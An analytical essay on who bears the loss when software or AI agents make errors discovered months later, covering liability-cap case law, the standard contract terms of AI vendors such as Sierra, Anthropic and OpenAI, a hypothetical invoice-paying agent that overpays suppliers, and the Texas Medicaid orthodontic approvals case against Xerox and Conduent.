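Justice Bridge's opinion in *Puget Sound Financial, L.L.C. v. Unisearch, Inc.* (2002) describes a lender that paid $25 for a search of public records for existing claims on a borrower's assets. The lender asked about "The Benefit Group, Inc.," the search firm found nothing, and the lender then lent $100,000. A year later the borrower defaulted, and the lender discovered that an insurer had an earlier claim, filed under "The Benefits Group, Inc." The search firm's invoices limited its liability to its fee, and the lender had received 47 of them before this search.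 The court held that the lender could recover at most $25. Justice Sanders, who had dissented in *Mortenson*, joined the decision.

The cap applied despite the year's delay and the lack of any warning, although the lender had bought the search because it did not want to examine the records itself. The trial judge had thought it an open question whether the firm had searched carefully enough, but few people would go to trial over $25, so a low cap can also prevent anyone from finding out who was at fault.

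The lender in *Puget Sound* did not claim that the search firm knew of the mistake, but the vendor in *Hou-Tex, Inc. v. Landmark Graphics* (Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals, 2000) did know of its bug. An oil company, Hou-Tex, hired a geological contractor, which used Landmark's SeisVision program to help choose where to drill. Because of the bug, the well was drilled more than 1,300 feet from the right place and was dry. Landmark had learned of the bug in August 1995, five months before drilling began, and had sent a corrected version to only some of its clients. Its developer spoke to the contractor's consultant every week, and they discussed other bugs but not this one.

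Hou-Tex still lost. The court held that the economic loss rule barred its negligence claim and that the "as is" terms in Landmark's agreements with users defeated its claim for breach of an express warranty. Its claim under Texas's deceptive practices law failed because Landmark had never communicated with Hou-Tex. The contractor had also disclaimed liability. A deployer's customer who loses money through an agent could likewise be blocked by the deployer's disclaimer and by the vendor's terms, which the customer never signed.

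The economic argument for leaving such losses with the user is weaker for AI agents. Timberline could not see its customers' bids, but an agent's vendor can often see how much money passes through its system and set its fee accordingly. Checking the agent's work is also a less practical safeguard, because a deployer that rechecks every invoice loses much of the benefit of using the agent. The Mortenson executive similarly told ENR that double-checking gets harder as programs become more sophisticated.

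A cap also gives a vendor little reason to report an error it has found. If the $760,000 net loss in the hypothetical example accumulated evenly, it would exceed the $240,000 cap in the fifth month. A vendor that knew of the error by then would owe nothing more under the contract for staying silent during the remaining nine months, so its only legal reason to report the error would be the exceptions to the cap.

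### When the seller knew

Courts still routinely enforce these limits, according to *The HR Software Loophole* (2026), an article in the Stanford Technology Law Review. The limits sometimes hurt the software company. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced one against a company that had leased its software to the owner of the payment network Zelle.

Fraud and deliberate harm are the main exceptions to contractual limits on liability. In *Grouse River Outfitters Ltd v. Oracle Corporation* (2018), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let a software customer's fraud claims go to trial but held its other claims to the contract's limits. In Justice Liu's 2025 opinion in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc*, a dispute between food companies, the California Supreme Court held that a limit that reduces damages without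 excluding them is invalid for wilful injury (Horvitz & Levy, *Contractually limiting damages for willful injury is not allowed*, 2025).

Some states also include gross negligence. New York State courts will not enforce a clause that protects a party from its own "reckless indifference to the rights of others". A vendor that knew its agent was overpaying suppliers and left it running might meet that description, though Timberline, which thought its bug was minor, probably would not. In Georgia, a judge let Delta Air Lines try to prove that the security company CrowdStrike was grossly negligent when it released a defective update (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025).

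Texas law is less favorable to buyers. According to a case note on JD Supra, a legal news site, the state's Supreme Court upheld a contract term that ruled out punitive damages even though a jury had found fraud. Because the buyers had kept the contract and sued for damages, the court held them to its terms.

English judges can also ask whether a liability clause is reasonable. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a case in which a software supplier could not rely on such a clause because its demonstrations had not shown the product's limitations.

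Under most of these exceptions, the buyer has to prove what the vendor knew or how recklessly it behaved, and the evidence is usually in the vendor's files. Mortenson obtained the memorandum only after suing on other grounds, almost 33 months after the bid. A deployer that expects to recover at most a year's fees may never sue, and so may never find a similar memorandum.

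## What AI agent vendors promise in their contracts

Courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, so what a deployer can recover for an error found late depends mostly on the contract it signed. Most vendors still sell agents on subscription software terms they have barely modified, according to *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) by the US law firm Faegre Drinker. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) points out that under such terms the customer often bears the loss when an agent wrongly authorises a supplier payment, even if the customer configured the agent correctly.

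### Three sets of standard terms

Sierra sells customer-service agents to businesses under its *Platform Services Agreement* (2026). Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 cover AI models, and a vendor accepts terms like these when it builds an agent on another company's model. The table shows the starting terms, and large customers can often negotiate better ones.

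| | Sierra (agents) | Anthropic (models) | OpenAI (models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty of performance | Platform works substantially as its documentation describes, for the whole term | None | Services match their documentation in all material respects, for the whole term |
| Outputs | May be inaccurate or incomplete; customer must evaluate them | "As is"; customer must evaluate them and decide when a person should review them | No promise of accuracy; customer must evaluate them |
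| Indemnity for the customer | Outsiders' intellectual property claims | Outsiders' intellectual property claims | Outsiders' intellectual property claims |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the 12 months before the first event that causes liability; twice that for some data breaches | Fees paid in the "previous 12 months" | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event that causes liability |
| Excluded losses | Indirect, incidental and consequential losses; lost profits, revenue and data | The same, plus anticipated savings | Indirect, incidental and consequential losses, including lost profits |
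| Records | Sierra returns or destroys customer data when the contract ends; no minimum period for logs | Anthropic destroys customer data on request; no minimum period for logs | OpenAI deletes customer content within 30 days of the contract's end |

A warranty that lasts for the whole term helps a deployer that finds errors late, because in April 2026 it still applies to what the agent did in February 2025. But Sierra and OpenAI promise only that the product will match its own manual. Fourteen months of overpayments look like a breach if the manual describes an agent that pays the price on the purchase order, but they may not if it describes one that helps finance staff process invoices. The vendor writes the manual and can revise it, so a careful deployer would keep a copy of the version it relied on.

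The disclaimers on outputs probably matter more. They were reasonable for chatbots, whose answers a person could check before using them. But Sierra also counts an agent's actions as outputs, as does the *Master Services Agreement* of Cognition, which sells coding agents. Sierra's customers must evaluate the accuracy of an output before relying or acting on it. If the output is a payment, the money has gone before anyone can evaluate it, unless the deployer has told the agent to wait for approval.

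Sierra's *Horizon Service-Specific Terms* (2026), which apply to agents that contact a company's customers on their own initiative, are more explicit about this. The company acknowledges that the agent acts without human review of each action, and agrees to treat whatever the agent does within its configuration as authorised by the company. Sierra's promise about the documentation still applies. The company must also defend and indemnify Sierra against third-party claims over those contacts, except where Sierra itself broke the contract.

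Vendors whose products handle payments set similar terms. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers are responsible for the transactions its agents make for them. They must monitor their accounts and promptly report any errors to the bank or payment provider. BILL (2025), a platform through which businesses pay their suppliers, holds customers liable for payments that contain errors. BILL may try to reverse a payment if the customer reports the error in time, but it does not have to. Ramp's October 2026 agreement requires customers to check generated content for accuracy before using it, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms.

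The deployer's bank is unlikely to pay either. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that a customer that gives its payment credentials to a third party, human or AI, is generally responsible for the resulting payments. The exceptions are when the bank broke its own security procedures or already knew the customer had withdrawn permission.

One US law could override some of these terms. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* points to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have enacted. It lets a user reverse a mistaken transaction if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, whatever the contract says. But the provision protects individuals, so it probably does little for a company that pays invoices.

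### What the deployer in the example would recover

Even if the deployer in the invoice example proves a breach of warranty and the loss counts as direct, the deployer still bears $520,000 because of the $240,000 cap.

Not counting any money suppliers return, the loss grows by $100,000 a month while the cap stays fixed. If the deployer had found the error after two months, the cap would have covered the whole overpayment. It covers 40% after six months and 17% after fourteen.

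The cap may be lower than $240,000, because Sierra counts the twelve months back from the first event that causes liability. In the example, that event is the first overpayment, in February 2025. If the deployer had paid only January's $20,000 by then, the cap would be $20,000. If it had paid nothing, the cap would be zero, although a court might not accept that. If it had paid for the year in advance, the cap would be the full $240,000.

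OpenAI counts back from "the event", but in fourteen months of overpayments, many events could qualify. Anthropic does not say what date its "previous 12 months" are counted back from. If an arbitrator counted back from the claim, a customer that had stopped using the service more than a year before finding the error would have a cap of zero. The lawyers who drafted these clauses were probably not thinking of errors that surface months later. A deployer could fix the problem by asking for a cap set at a fixed sum, or at twelve months of fees whether or not it has paid them yet.

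None of the three companies uses the 90-day warranty that was common in older software licences. If the deployer's contract had included one starting on 1 February 2025, it would have expired at the start of May, eleven months before anyone found the error. If the warranty required the deployer to report the defect within 90 days, the deployer would recover nothing. If it only required the defect to occur within that period, the deployer could claim for the first three months of overpayments, which total $300,000, or $120,000 after the suppliers' refunds.

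All three companies exclude incidental losses. Under US sales law, these include the reasonable expenses of dealing with a breach, so the deployer might not recover the $200,000 it spent on tracing. The exclusion makes no difference in this case, because the $560,000 that suppliers kept is already more than twice the cap. A Sierra customer also could not withhold its fees until the vendor compensated it, because the contract forbids either side to deduct what it believes the other owes.

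OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and ConductAtlas recorded the same exceptions in 2026. Sierra does not limit its liability for fraud. A vendor that knew about the overpayments and kept quiet might lose its protection under either clause.

The vendor is unlikely to be able to pass the loss on to the model provider. Anthropic does not warrant that its models will perform at all. Stern and Greenwood found that many model providers place heavy liability on the companies that build agents, sometimes without a cap. Under OpenAI's agreement, a vendor must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim related to the vendor's application, and the agreement's liability cap does not apply. If the deployer sued OpenAI instead of the vendor, the vendor could still have to pay. A vendor that promises its customers more than its model provider promises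 it must cover the difference itself.

### Selling the work instead of the software

In outsourcing contracts, the provider is normally responsible for what its staff do. Faegre Drinker suggests treating AI agents the same way. The vendor would run the agent itself and sell the finished work, such as paid invoices, as a managed service, instead of licensing the agent to the deployer. The vendor would then be responsible for quality and could pass on some of the savings from using agents through a lower price. The contract would set measurable standards for things like quality, timeliness and throughput.

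If the vendor refuses that role, the firm's second choice is an ordinary software contract that also includes performance measures, such as error rates. Current contracts usually guarantee only that the software will be available, so an agent could overpay suppliers without breaching that guarantee.

A performance standard protects the customer only as much as the remedy for missing it. Suppose the vendor promises that its agent will pay 99.5% of invoice value correctly, and refunds a tenth of the monthly fee for any month it falls short. The agent in the example falls short every month, so over fourteen months the vendor would refund $28,000, less than 4% of the net loss.

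It would return even that only if somebody noticed, so the standard needs a check that does not depend on the vendor's own records.

A random sample would be enough to detect many kinds of error. If one invoice in fifty is wrong, 150 invoices picked at random will include at least one wrong one about 95% of the time. Somebody has to compare each of the 150 with the purchase order and the supplier's contract, and recognise the error. That might take a few days a month, which costs little compared with a loss of $100,000 a month. The sample would not catch an error confined to a handful of very large invoices, so those need checking separately.

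Faegre Drinker also considers contracts that measure an agent's savings against past spending, but concedes that these do not deal with accuracy. In the example, the deployer could have cut its accounts department and recorded a healthy saving in each of the fourteen months despite the agent's errors. The firm wants the time people spend reviewing the agent's work to count against the savings, which would at least stop a vendor from taking credit for work that its customer's staff still do.

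### The argument over control

Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* describes how customers and vendors argue over liability when a vendor uses AI to do contracted work. Customers argue that the vendor chose to use AI, chose the model and can best test the results, so a security flaw in AI-written code should count as the vendor's mistake, just as it would if a programmer had made it. Vendors answer that AI outputs are probabilistic and depend heavily on what the customer supplies. They also argue that open-ended liability is out of proportion to their fees, particularly when the damage appears well after delivery.

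The law firm's compromise assigns each risk to the party that controls it. The vendor is responsible for meeting the specification and testing properly. The customer is responsible for its data and instructions, later changes to the work, and any review it agreed to do. With a financial model, the vendor would be responsible for building it to specification, and the customer for a decision based on flawed figures it had supplied.

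This seems right in principle, but it works better for a one-off report than for an agent that pays bills every day. In the invoice example, the deployer set the agent's permissions and supplied the price lists, and the vendor designed the matching and picked the model. If the agent paid an old price because nobody had uploaded the new contract, the deployer controlled the cause, but if the agent misread the new contract, the vendor did. After fourteen months the two companies may be unable to establish which happened, and each will have had plenty of chances to notice the error.

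Vendors can fairly say that a deployer can check an agent before and after it goes live. Loeb, a law firm that litigates failed software projects, advises companies to test new systems on their own data and to run them in parallel with the old ones for processes such as payroll and the financial close. Short trials miss rare failures, but a deployer that never checks a sample of its payments afterwards is hard to defend. A deployer would also have less reason to check for errors if the vendor refunded every loss in full.

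The vendor's objection about price is harder to assess. In the example, the agent handles $60 million a year for a fee of $240,000, or 0.4% of the money. An overpayment of 2% costs five times the fee. If one customer in ten suffered a loss like the deployer's each year, a vendor that covered such losses in full would have to charge every customer about $76,000 more, an increase of nearly a third. If one in a hundred did, the increase would be about 3%, which most customers would probably pay gladly.

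Nobody outside the vendors seems to know which of those is closer to the truth. A vendor with hundreds of customers can find out far more easily than any single customer can. That is a reason to leave at least part of the risk with the vendor, since a company that can estimate a risk can also price it.

### Paying by the outcome

Some vendors charge for results instead of access. Whether they must repay a fee when a result later turns out to be wrong depends on what the contract counts as a result. For Sierra, the customer's order defines this. According to AWS, which lists Sierra's platform on its marketplace, each private offer defines the outcomes and how to count them.

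Intercom publishes its billing rule for Fin, an agent that answers customers' questions. It charges for each conversation that Fin resolves, including those where it only assumes that the customer was satisfied. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the charge, even in a later billing period. This gives buyers limited protection against errors found late, and few vendors publish terms as clear.

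But the refund depends on whether the customer returns to the same conversation, not on whether the answer was right. Customers who believe wrong advice do not return, and neither do those who give up or telephone instead. Errors are most likely to stay hidden in these cases.

The pricing also gives Intercom a financial reason to prefer that Fin answer rather than ask a clarifying question. If Fin asks and the customer does not reply, Intercom charges nothing, which is fair to the buyer. Intercom has a reputation to protect and may well ignore this incentive. A vendor of agents that pay invoices would have a stronger incentive of the same kind, because an agent that stops to ask about a price completes fewer payments.

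Intercom gives new customers broader protection at first. Under its *Fin Guarantee*, an eligible new customer that cancels within the refund period gets back what it paid for resolutions during that period, up to $1 million. The guarantee applies once, to the customer's first purchase. Afterwards the fees are non-refundable, and AWS's marketplace listing for Intercom has the same policy, except where the law requires a refund.

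Outcome pricing protects a customer from paying for bad work, but a refund of fees would cover little of the deployer's loss in the invoice example. Suppose the 2% overpayment came from paying one invoice in fifty twice, and the vendor returned its fee for each of those invoices. The deployer paid $280,000 in fees over fourteen months, so it would get back about $5,600. Even if the vendor returned all $280,000, the deployer would still be $480,000 short.

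### Clauses written for late discovery

A deployer with some bargaining power can ask for terms that directly address errors that surface months later. Some of these terms cost the vendor much more than others.

The cheapest remedy is probably a duty to disclose known errors. A vendor that finds a fault while helping one customer would have, say, a few weeks to tell every other customer the fault could affect. Timberline and Landmark both knew about the bugs in their software and told only some of their users. Sierra's main agreement contains no such duty. OpenAI promises to email customers when an update materially reduces what its services can do, but that is different from telling them that a service has been making mistakes. Sending the notice costs almost nothing. Vendors will dislike the claims and cancellations that follow, although the error caused those costs and staying silent would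 only have delayed them.

To find out why an agent overpaid a supplier, an investigator needs retained logs that record what the agent read, what steps it took and which version of the model it used. Clifford Chance warns that without an explicit right to these logs a customer may have no access to them, even though the customer has to explain the agent's behaviour to auditors and regulators. Storing text is cheap, but security costs the vendor more because it has to protect years of invoices and bank details that are worth stealing.

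The vendor's own contracts can cause the deployer to lose records. OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days after its agreement ends, unless the two have agreed otherwise in writing or the law requires OpenAI to keep it. The customer here is the vendor, so if the vendor switched to another model provider, OpenAI's copy of the record would be deleted and the deployer might never hear about it. The deployer should therefore either ask the vendor to keep its own copy or make regular copies itself.

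A deployer would like to rerun a disputed invoice through the system that originally processed it, but a vendor that rents its model cannot promise to preserve it after the provider retires it. The vendor can promise to record which version handled each payment. It can also run a set of old invoices through a new version before switching and compare the results. This is ordinary software testing that vendors should probably do anyway.

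Audit rights are more intrusive. Faegre Drinker notes that ordinary software contracts let the vendor audit whether the customer has paid for enough licences, but give the customer no right to audit the vendor's systems. OpenAI will supply its latest independent audit reports once a year, but those concern security. A deployer can check a sample of its own payments without anyone's permission, but it needs the vendor's help to find the cause of any errors. That help takes up engineers' time and may expose trade secrets or other customers' data. A right to bring in an independent auditor after a sample turns up errors would meet most of the need without giving every customer access to the vendor's systems at any time.

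The next clause is a warranty that runs from discovery, so the deployer could claim within, for example, 90 days of finding an error, however long ago the agent made it. If a warranty already covers the whole term, as Sierra's does, the clause would mostly help a deployer that finds the error after the contract has ended. The vendor could never be sure that a customer had no more claims to make. A final date for claims, perhaps three years after the payment, would reduce that uncertainty. If one customer in twenty made a claim each year that reached the $240,000 cap, the average cost would be $12,000 per customer, or 5% of the fee.

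Few companies will sue over a modest sum, but a deployer that holds back part of the fee doesn't have to. It might keep 10% of each year's fee, $24,000 in the example, until someone independent has sampled that year's payments. At a 10% annual cost of capital, a twelve-month wait costs the vendor $2,400. The vendor will worry more that the deployer will invent reasons not to pay, so the contract should fix the sampling method and the error rate in advance. The amount held back is small compared with the loss, but the arrangement would have forced somebody to look at the payments by early 2026.

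These terms help the deployer find or prove errors, but only a higher cap changes how much it recovers. Morgan Lewis supports separate or higher caps for specific risks such as data protection and regulatory violations, while ordinary defects stay under the general cap, and the first remedy for them is to correct or redo the work. That remedy is nearly useless for an overpayment, because reprocessing the invoice correctly does not bring the money back. Payment errors therefore seem to belong with the specific risks that get separate or higher caps.

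Sierra already doubles its cap for some data breaches. Doubling it for payment errors too would return $480,000 to the deployer in the example, leaving it with a loss of $280,000. Tripling the cap would reduce that loss to $40,000. Tying the cap to the money the agent handles could also make more sense. At 1% of a year's payments, the vendor would owe up to $600,000. A higher cap is the most expensive of the clauses and the one a vendor has most reason to refuse, especially a young company that a few such claims could bankrupt. Unless an insurer backs it, a promise of $600,000 from a vendor that cannot pay is worth less than a promise of $240,000 from one that can.

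Clifford Chance thinks buyers of high-value or custom-built agents may win higher liability caps, broader indemnities and audit rights, while buyers of off-the-shelf tools may have no room to negotiate. It expects suppliers to offer better terms as adoption grows, as they did with earlier subscription software. Until then, a small deployer's best protection is to limit what the agent can pay without a person's approval.

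## Texas and Xerox: eight years of unchecked Medicaid approvals

Human approval protects a payer only if someone examines the file first. From January 2004 to March 2012, Texas relied on a contractor to review requests for publicly funded orthodontic work. Clerks without medical knowledge approved most of them without examining the X-rays. The state later sued. In its complaint, it put spending on the treatment over those years at $1.1 billion, the Texas Tribune reported in 2014.

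The money came from Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes that the federal government and the states fund together. In Texas, Medicaid paid for braces only when a child's teeth were misaligned enough to be a severe handicap, and a dentist needed approval before starting treatment. The contractor that gave the approvals began as part of ACS. Xerox bought ACS in 2010 and later spun the business off as Conduent.

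### How a request became an approval

The Office of Inspector General at the federal health department (HHS) interviewed the contractor's staff for its audit *Texas Did Not Ensure That the Prior-Authorization Process Was Used to Determine* (2014). A dentist sent in a treatment plan, X-rays, photographs and a score sheet that gave points for nine conditions. A clerk checked that the file was complete, verified the score and looked for earlier treatment. The clerk approved requests that scored at least 26, but those with a lower score, or for a child under 12, went to the contractor's dental director, who was generally the only person there qualified to judge them. Between 80% and 90% of requests did not go to a dentist for review.

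In its reply to the auditors, Texas said that the clerks looked for a bar code showing that X-rays were enclosed, then left the X-rays in the packaging. So most cases were decided on a number written down by the dentist who would be paid for the treatment.

The approval records did not show whether a dentist had studied the X-rays or a clerk had checked for a bar code. A Xerox spokesman told the dental news site DrBicuspid, for its article *OIG*, that Texas had received monthly reports on the authorised treatments. Reports like these can show that approvals are rising, but not whether they are correct.

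The contractor also paid its workers by the number of claims they processed, according to a television report recounted in a Texas appeals court opinion, *State of Texas v. Alexandra Alvarez, Joshua LaFountain, Dr. Christine Ellis, D.D.S* (FindLaw). A former employee said the company rewarded people for "ignoring problem claims".

Dentists and families had little reason to question an approval, since the dentist got paid and the child got braces. A wrongful refusal would probably have prompted a phone call. Dentists could also learn how to get requests approved. Texas Medicaid's orthodontic payments rose from $6.5 million in 2003 to $220.5 million in 2010, while enrolment grew by a third.

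Proper reviews would have cost the contractor little compared with the $527 million Texas paid it from 2011 to 2013 to process all types of Medicaid claims. The contractor approved braces for about 80,000 children in a year, or roughly 320 per working day. At five minutes a file, three or four dentists could have done the reviews.

### Why the 2008 audit did not end it

The state's own inspector general found the problem in August 2008. According to the Texas Tribune, its auditors reported that one dentist was reviewing roughly a tenth of orthodontic claims and that staff without dental licences handled the rest. The contractor kept working the same way for three more years.

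The audit's wording was mild. Its overall finding was "partial compliance", according to TDMR, an advocacy site for Texas dentists. The Texas Health and Human Services Commission, which ran Medicaid, later summarised the audit for legislators and listed "an opportunity for improvement" in orthodontic approvals. An official who read that might have expected a training problem rather than hundreds of millions of dollars in bad payments.

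The contractor also denied wrongdoing. In 2008 it said that its contract did not require a licensed dentist to review routine claims, as the Texas Tribune later reported. The contract did require staff to check every request for medical necessity. These staff had to be "medically knowledgeable", but the contract did not define the phrase. Texas argued, reasonably, that the phrase had an ordinary meaning and that clerical staff did not fit it.

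In May 2009 the state asked the contractor in writing how it was running the programme. By the state's account, the company replied that it followed the approved policies and that its dental director reviewed requests that did not meet the medical criteria. The claim about the director was close to the truth, because files that scored below 26 did go to the director, but the reply left out the files that scored 26 or more, which were the majority.

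Officials could also read the contractor's work instructions online. According to these, the dental director reviewed every request, including the X-rays. The company corrected the instructions only after the state sent it a formal notice of deficiency in May 2011. Texas had therefore twice checked the contractor's description of its process without checking the process itself.

Texas told federal auditors that it could not be expected to duplicate work it was paying a contractor to do. The auditors answered that the state was still responsible for the contractor's compliance. Both points have some force, but Texas could have checked the contractor's work without redoing all of it. The auditors' report for the HHS Office of Inspector General, *Texas Paid Millions for Unallowable Medicaid Orthodontic Services*, found that 89 of 106 sampled approvals broke Medicaid's rules. In 78 of those,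 the child did not qualify, and in the other 11, the file had too little information to tell. At that rate, a dentist who reviewed three random files would have had a more than 99% chance of finding at least one bad approval.

Two other things probably weakened the state's response. The federal government paid about 70 cents of every Medicaid dollar, so Texas bore less than a third of the cost of a bad approval. Replacing the contractor was risky because it processed claims for the whole Medicaid programme. State officials later said they had kept the company because they feared patients would lose access to care. A second contract with the company took effect in August 2010, two years after the audit. The Texas Tribune valued it at $759 million over five years.

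The federal audit *Prior Authorization of Medicaid Orthodontic Services in Texas* covers 149,164 approvals from September 2008 to May 2011 and estimates that Medicaid made at least $191.4 million in improper payments. All of those payments came after the state's auditors had reported the problem.

Press coverage brought faster action. On 13 May 2011, the Dallas television station WFAA published an article in which an orthodontist said there was no legitimate approval process. The deficiency notice came five days later. By October a dentist was reviewing every request, and in March 2012 Texas moved most patients to managed care, where insurers take over such decisions. Orthodontic spending fell from $126.7 million in fiscal 2012 to $43.7 million in fiscal 2013.

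### Why Texas sued under an anti-fraud law

In May 2014 the state gave notice that it was ending the contract and sued Xerox under the Texas Medicaid Fraud Prevention Act. It could have sued for breach of contract instead, and its termination letter accused the company of a material breach. But under the statute the state could recover much more money and had to prove less.

The Texas Supreme Court's *In re Xerox Corporation and Xerox State Healthcare, LLC* (2018) sets out what a company owes when its unlawful act results in a Medicaid payment. The company owes the full payment, even if the money went to someone else, plus twice that amount, interest, the state's legal costs and a penalty of at least $5,500 for each act. Tripling the federal auditors' estimate gives $574 million before interest, legal costs and penalties. A lawyer working for the state's inspector general told the Texas Tribune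 that the case could bring in up to $2 billion.

In a contract case, Texas would have had to prove what it lost, child by child or with an agreed sample. Under the statute, it has to prove that an unlawful act led to a payment, and the size of the payment determines the amount it can recover. For some unlawful acts, but not all, it must prove that the payment was unauthorised. The state must also show that the company acted "knowingly", which the statute defines to include conscious indifference and reckless disregard for the truth. That definition may cover a company that lets clerks approve unopened files.

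Xerox denied fraud and said it had always been transparent. It also said Texas had known about the approval process and accepted it, and no court ever decided whether that was true.

The statute gives companies a reason to report their own errors early. A company that tells the attorney general everything it knows within 30 days of learning of an unlawful act, before any investigation begins, owes at most double the payment, and possibly nothing. Liability caps in private contracts tend to discourage early reporting. The drawback of the 30-day limit is that a company that waits two months loses the discount and then has little legal reason to report the error.

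### What the 2018 ruling decided

Xerox wanted the dentists who had requested the approvals and received the money to pay part of the bill. Under Texas's proportionate-responsibility law, a jury in an ordinary negligence case divides the damages according to each party's share of the fault. Xerox tried to bring 27 dental providers into the lawsuit as parties and to name nearly 70 as responsible for part of the harm.

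The Texas Supreme Court refused for two reasons. The proportionate-responsibility law applies to suits for damages, and the court held that payments under the anti-fraud statute are penalties, because a company can owe them even if Medicaid lost nothing. Sharing the payments would also undermine the statute's rewards for informants. An insider who took part in a fraud can report it and collect part of what the state recovers, but few would do so if the company could then make them pay part of what it owed.

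That was all the court decided about Xerox. It said it was not considering whether the claims had merit. It also left open whether a jury could consider the dentists' conduct when setting the penalty for each act.

The Texas Tribune went further than the court, reporting that it had ruled Xerox, and not the dentists, responsible for $1 billion in fraudulent payments. The court had not found anyone liable, and Texas was suing dentists separately. Krochtengel (2018), in *Xerox Can't Blame Doctors In $1B Texas Medicaid Fraud Row*, was more careful, writing for Law360 that the company now faced "potential sole liability". Even "sole" is a little strong, because although Xerox could not reduce what it might owe by blaming the dentists, they could still owe money themselves.

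The ruling made Xerox's position much worse, because a jury that thought the dentists were 80% to blame could no longer cut what Xerox owed by 80%.

### What Texas got back

The two sides settled in February 2019 for $235.9 million. The company admitted no wrongdoing, as Bloomberg Law's *Former Xerox Subsidiary Owes Texas $236M Over Medicaid Claims* (2019) reports.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spending on Medicaid orthodontics, January 2004 to March 2012 | $1.1 billion |
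| Improper payments, September 2008 to May 2011 (federal estimate) | at least $191.4 million |
| Federal share of those improper payments | $133.4 million |
| Settlement, February 2019 | $235.9 million |
| Part for the state's losses | $212.3 million |
| Part for its legal fees and costs | $23.6 million |

The federal estimate covers less than three of the eight years, so comparing the $212.3 million with it makes the recovery look more complete than it was. If half of the $1.1 billion paid for treatment that did not qualify, the state recovered about two-fifths of the loss, seven to fifteen years after paying the dentists.

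Texas may not have kept most of the money either. The federal auditors recommended that the state refund $133.4 million, plus the federal share of any improper payments made after the period they examined. Texas told DrBicuspid that it would pay the refund from the money it won from Xerox. If it did, it kept about $79 million of the $212.3 million. It is unclear whether the federal government received its share.

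The dentists bore some of the cost while the larger case went on. The state withheld Medicaid payments from dentists it was investigating, and one in Houston sold two of his three clinics. The dentists said they had relied on the contractor's approvals, and some sued the contractor. Krochtengel reports that the Texas Supreme Court stopped the dentists from pursuing claims against the state.

Three whistleblowers who had sued the contractor in 2012 were due to share in the settlement. A trial court awarded them 17.5% of the $212.3 million, which came to about $48 million with interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Court Wipes Out $48 Million Whistleblower Medicaid Award* (2026). An appeals court threw out the entire award in April 2026. The version of the statute that applied denies a reward to people who sue over a fraud the news media have already exposed, unless they were an original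 source of the information. The judges held that WFAA's reports had exposed the fraud in 2011.

To win that appeal, Texas argued that news reports, audits and legislative hearings had revealed the contractor's failures before the whistleblowers sued. In 2014, it had told federal auditors that the contractor's misrepresentations had kept it from discovering those failures. The two positions are just about compatible, since most of the news came out in 2011 and the reassurances date from 2009, but they are harder to reconcile with the 2008 audit.

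### Why Conduent paid and Xerox did not

Texas had sued both Xerox Corporation and the subsidiary that did the work. By 2019 the subsidiary belonged to Conduent, which paid the whole settlement. Xerox told the trade site Industry Analysts in a statement that it did not pay because it had neither performed the services nor managed the contract. It added that subsidiaries of ACS had signed the original contract in 2003, seven years before Xerox bought ACS.

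This follows the usual rule that a company's debts stay with the company when its owner changes. A parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts unless it took part in the wrongdoing or promised to pay. Texas might have tried to prove that Xerox took part, since Xerox owned the business from 2010, the year the second contract began. The case settled, so no court had to decide whether it did.

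When a company spins off a subsidiary, it gives its shareholders the shares in the new company. Xerox shareholders who kept both sets of shares therefore paid for the settlement through Conduent. Any who sold their Conduent shares early passed the risk to the buyers, who may have paid a lower price because of it.

Such changes are more likely to matter when an error is discovered late. In 14 months a vendor of AI agents will probably still have the same owner, but over several years it may be sold, merged or split up. The deployer's claim would survive a sale of the vendor's shares, but it might be worth much less if the vendor had sold its profitable business to another company and kept only its debts. Unlike Conduent, a small software company could not afford to pay $235.9 million.

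### The fight with the insurers

Conduent wanted its professional liability insurers to pay. AIG, the main one, refused in 2014 because the policy excluded losses from fraud, which Texas had alleged. The policy dated from May 2012, after the contractor had lost most of the orthodontic work, but such cover usually depends on when the claim is made rather than when the mistake happened.

The anti-fraud statute let Texas demand triple the money from Conduent, but it also made an insurer less likely to pay any of it. Late in 2018 Conduent pressed Texas to add claims for breach of contract and negligence to its lawsuit. Texas resisted for weeks, then added them on 15 February 2019 and settled three days later. The agreement attributed the $212.3 million to breaches of contract and nothing to penalties. The day after it was signed, the attorney general's office announced a "Medicaid Fraud Settlement",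 wording that remains in the title of the HHS Office of Inspector General's *AG Paxton Recovers Record $236 Million for Texas in Medicaid Fraud Settlement* (2019).

By then Conduent had sued the insurers in Delaware. The court ruled in 2019 that the state's civil investigation already counted as a claim under the policy, according to LexBlog's *Governmental Civil Investigations Trigger Insurers' Duties to Defend and Indemnify* (2019). In 2021 the court ruled that the insurers had broken their duty to pay for Conduent's defence against Texas.

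In February 2022 a jury considered whether the insurers also had to pay for the settlement. It found that Conduent had arranged the settlement through fraud and in bad faith, which Mayer Brown (2022), a law firm for AIG, announced as a major victory. It also found that the settlement was reasonable and that Conduent had not colluded with Texas. The judge threw out the verdict a year later, mainly because AIG's lawyers had repeatedly used material she had restricted or excluded, and because she had let in unreliable written testimony from a Texas official.

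The Delaware Supreme Court's *AIG Specialty Insurance Company v. Conduent State Healthcare, LLC* (2025) upheld her decision. It also held that the fraud exclusion did not bar coverage, because the parties had allocated the loss to the contract claims. The court rejected the insurers' objection that Conduent had settled without their consent, saying they had given up the right to consent by wrongly refusing to defend the company.

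This part of the ruling is good for companies whose errors lead to fraud allegations, but it is a little uncomfortable. The facts Texas alleged hardly changed between 2014 and 2019. If coverage depends on a settlement's label, the two sides to a lawsuit can choose the label that makes an insurer pay. The insurers can still argue that Conduent did this, and if a new jury agrees, they will owe nothing for the settlement.

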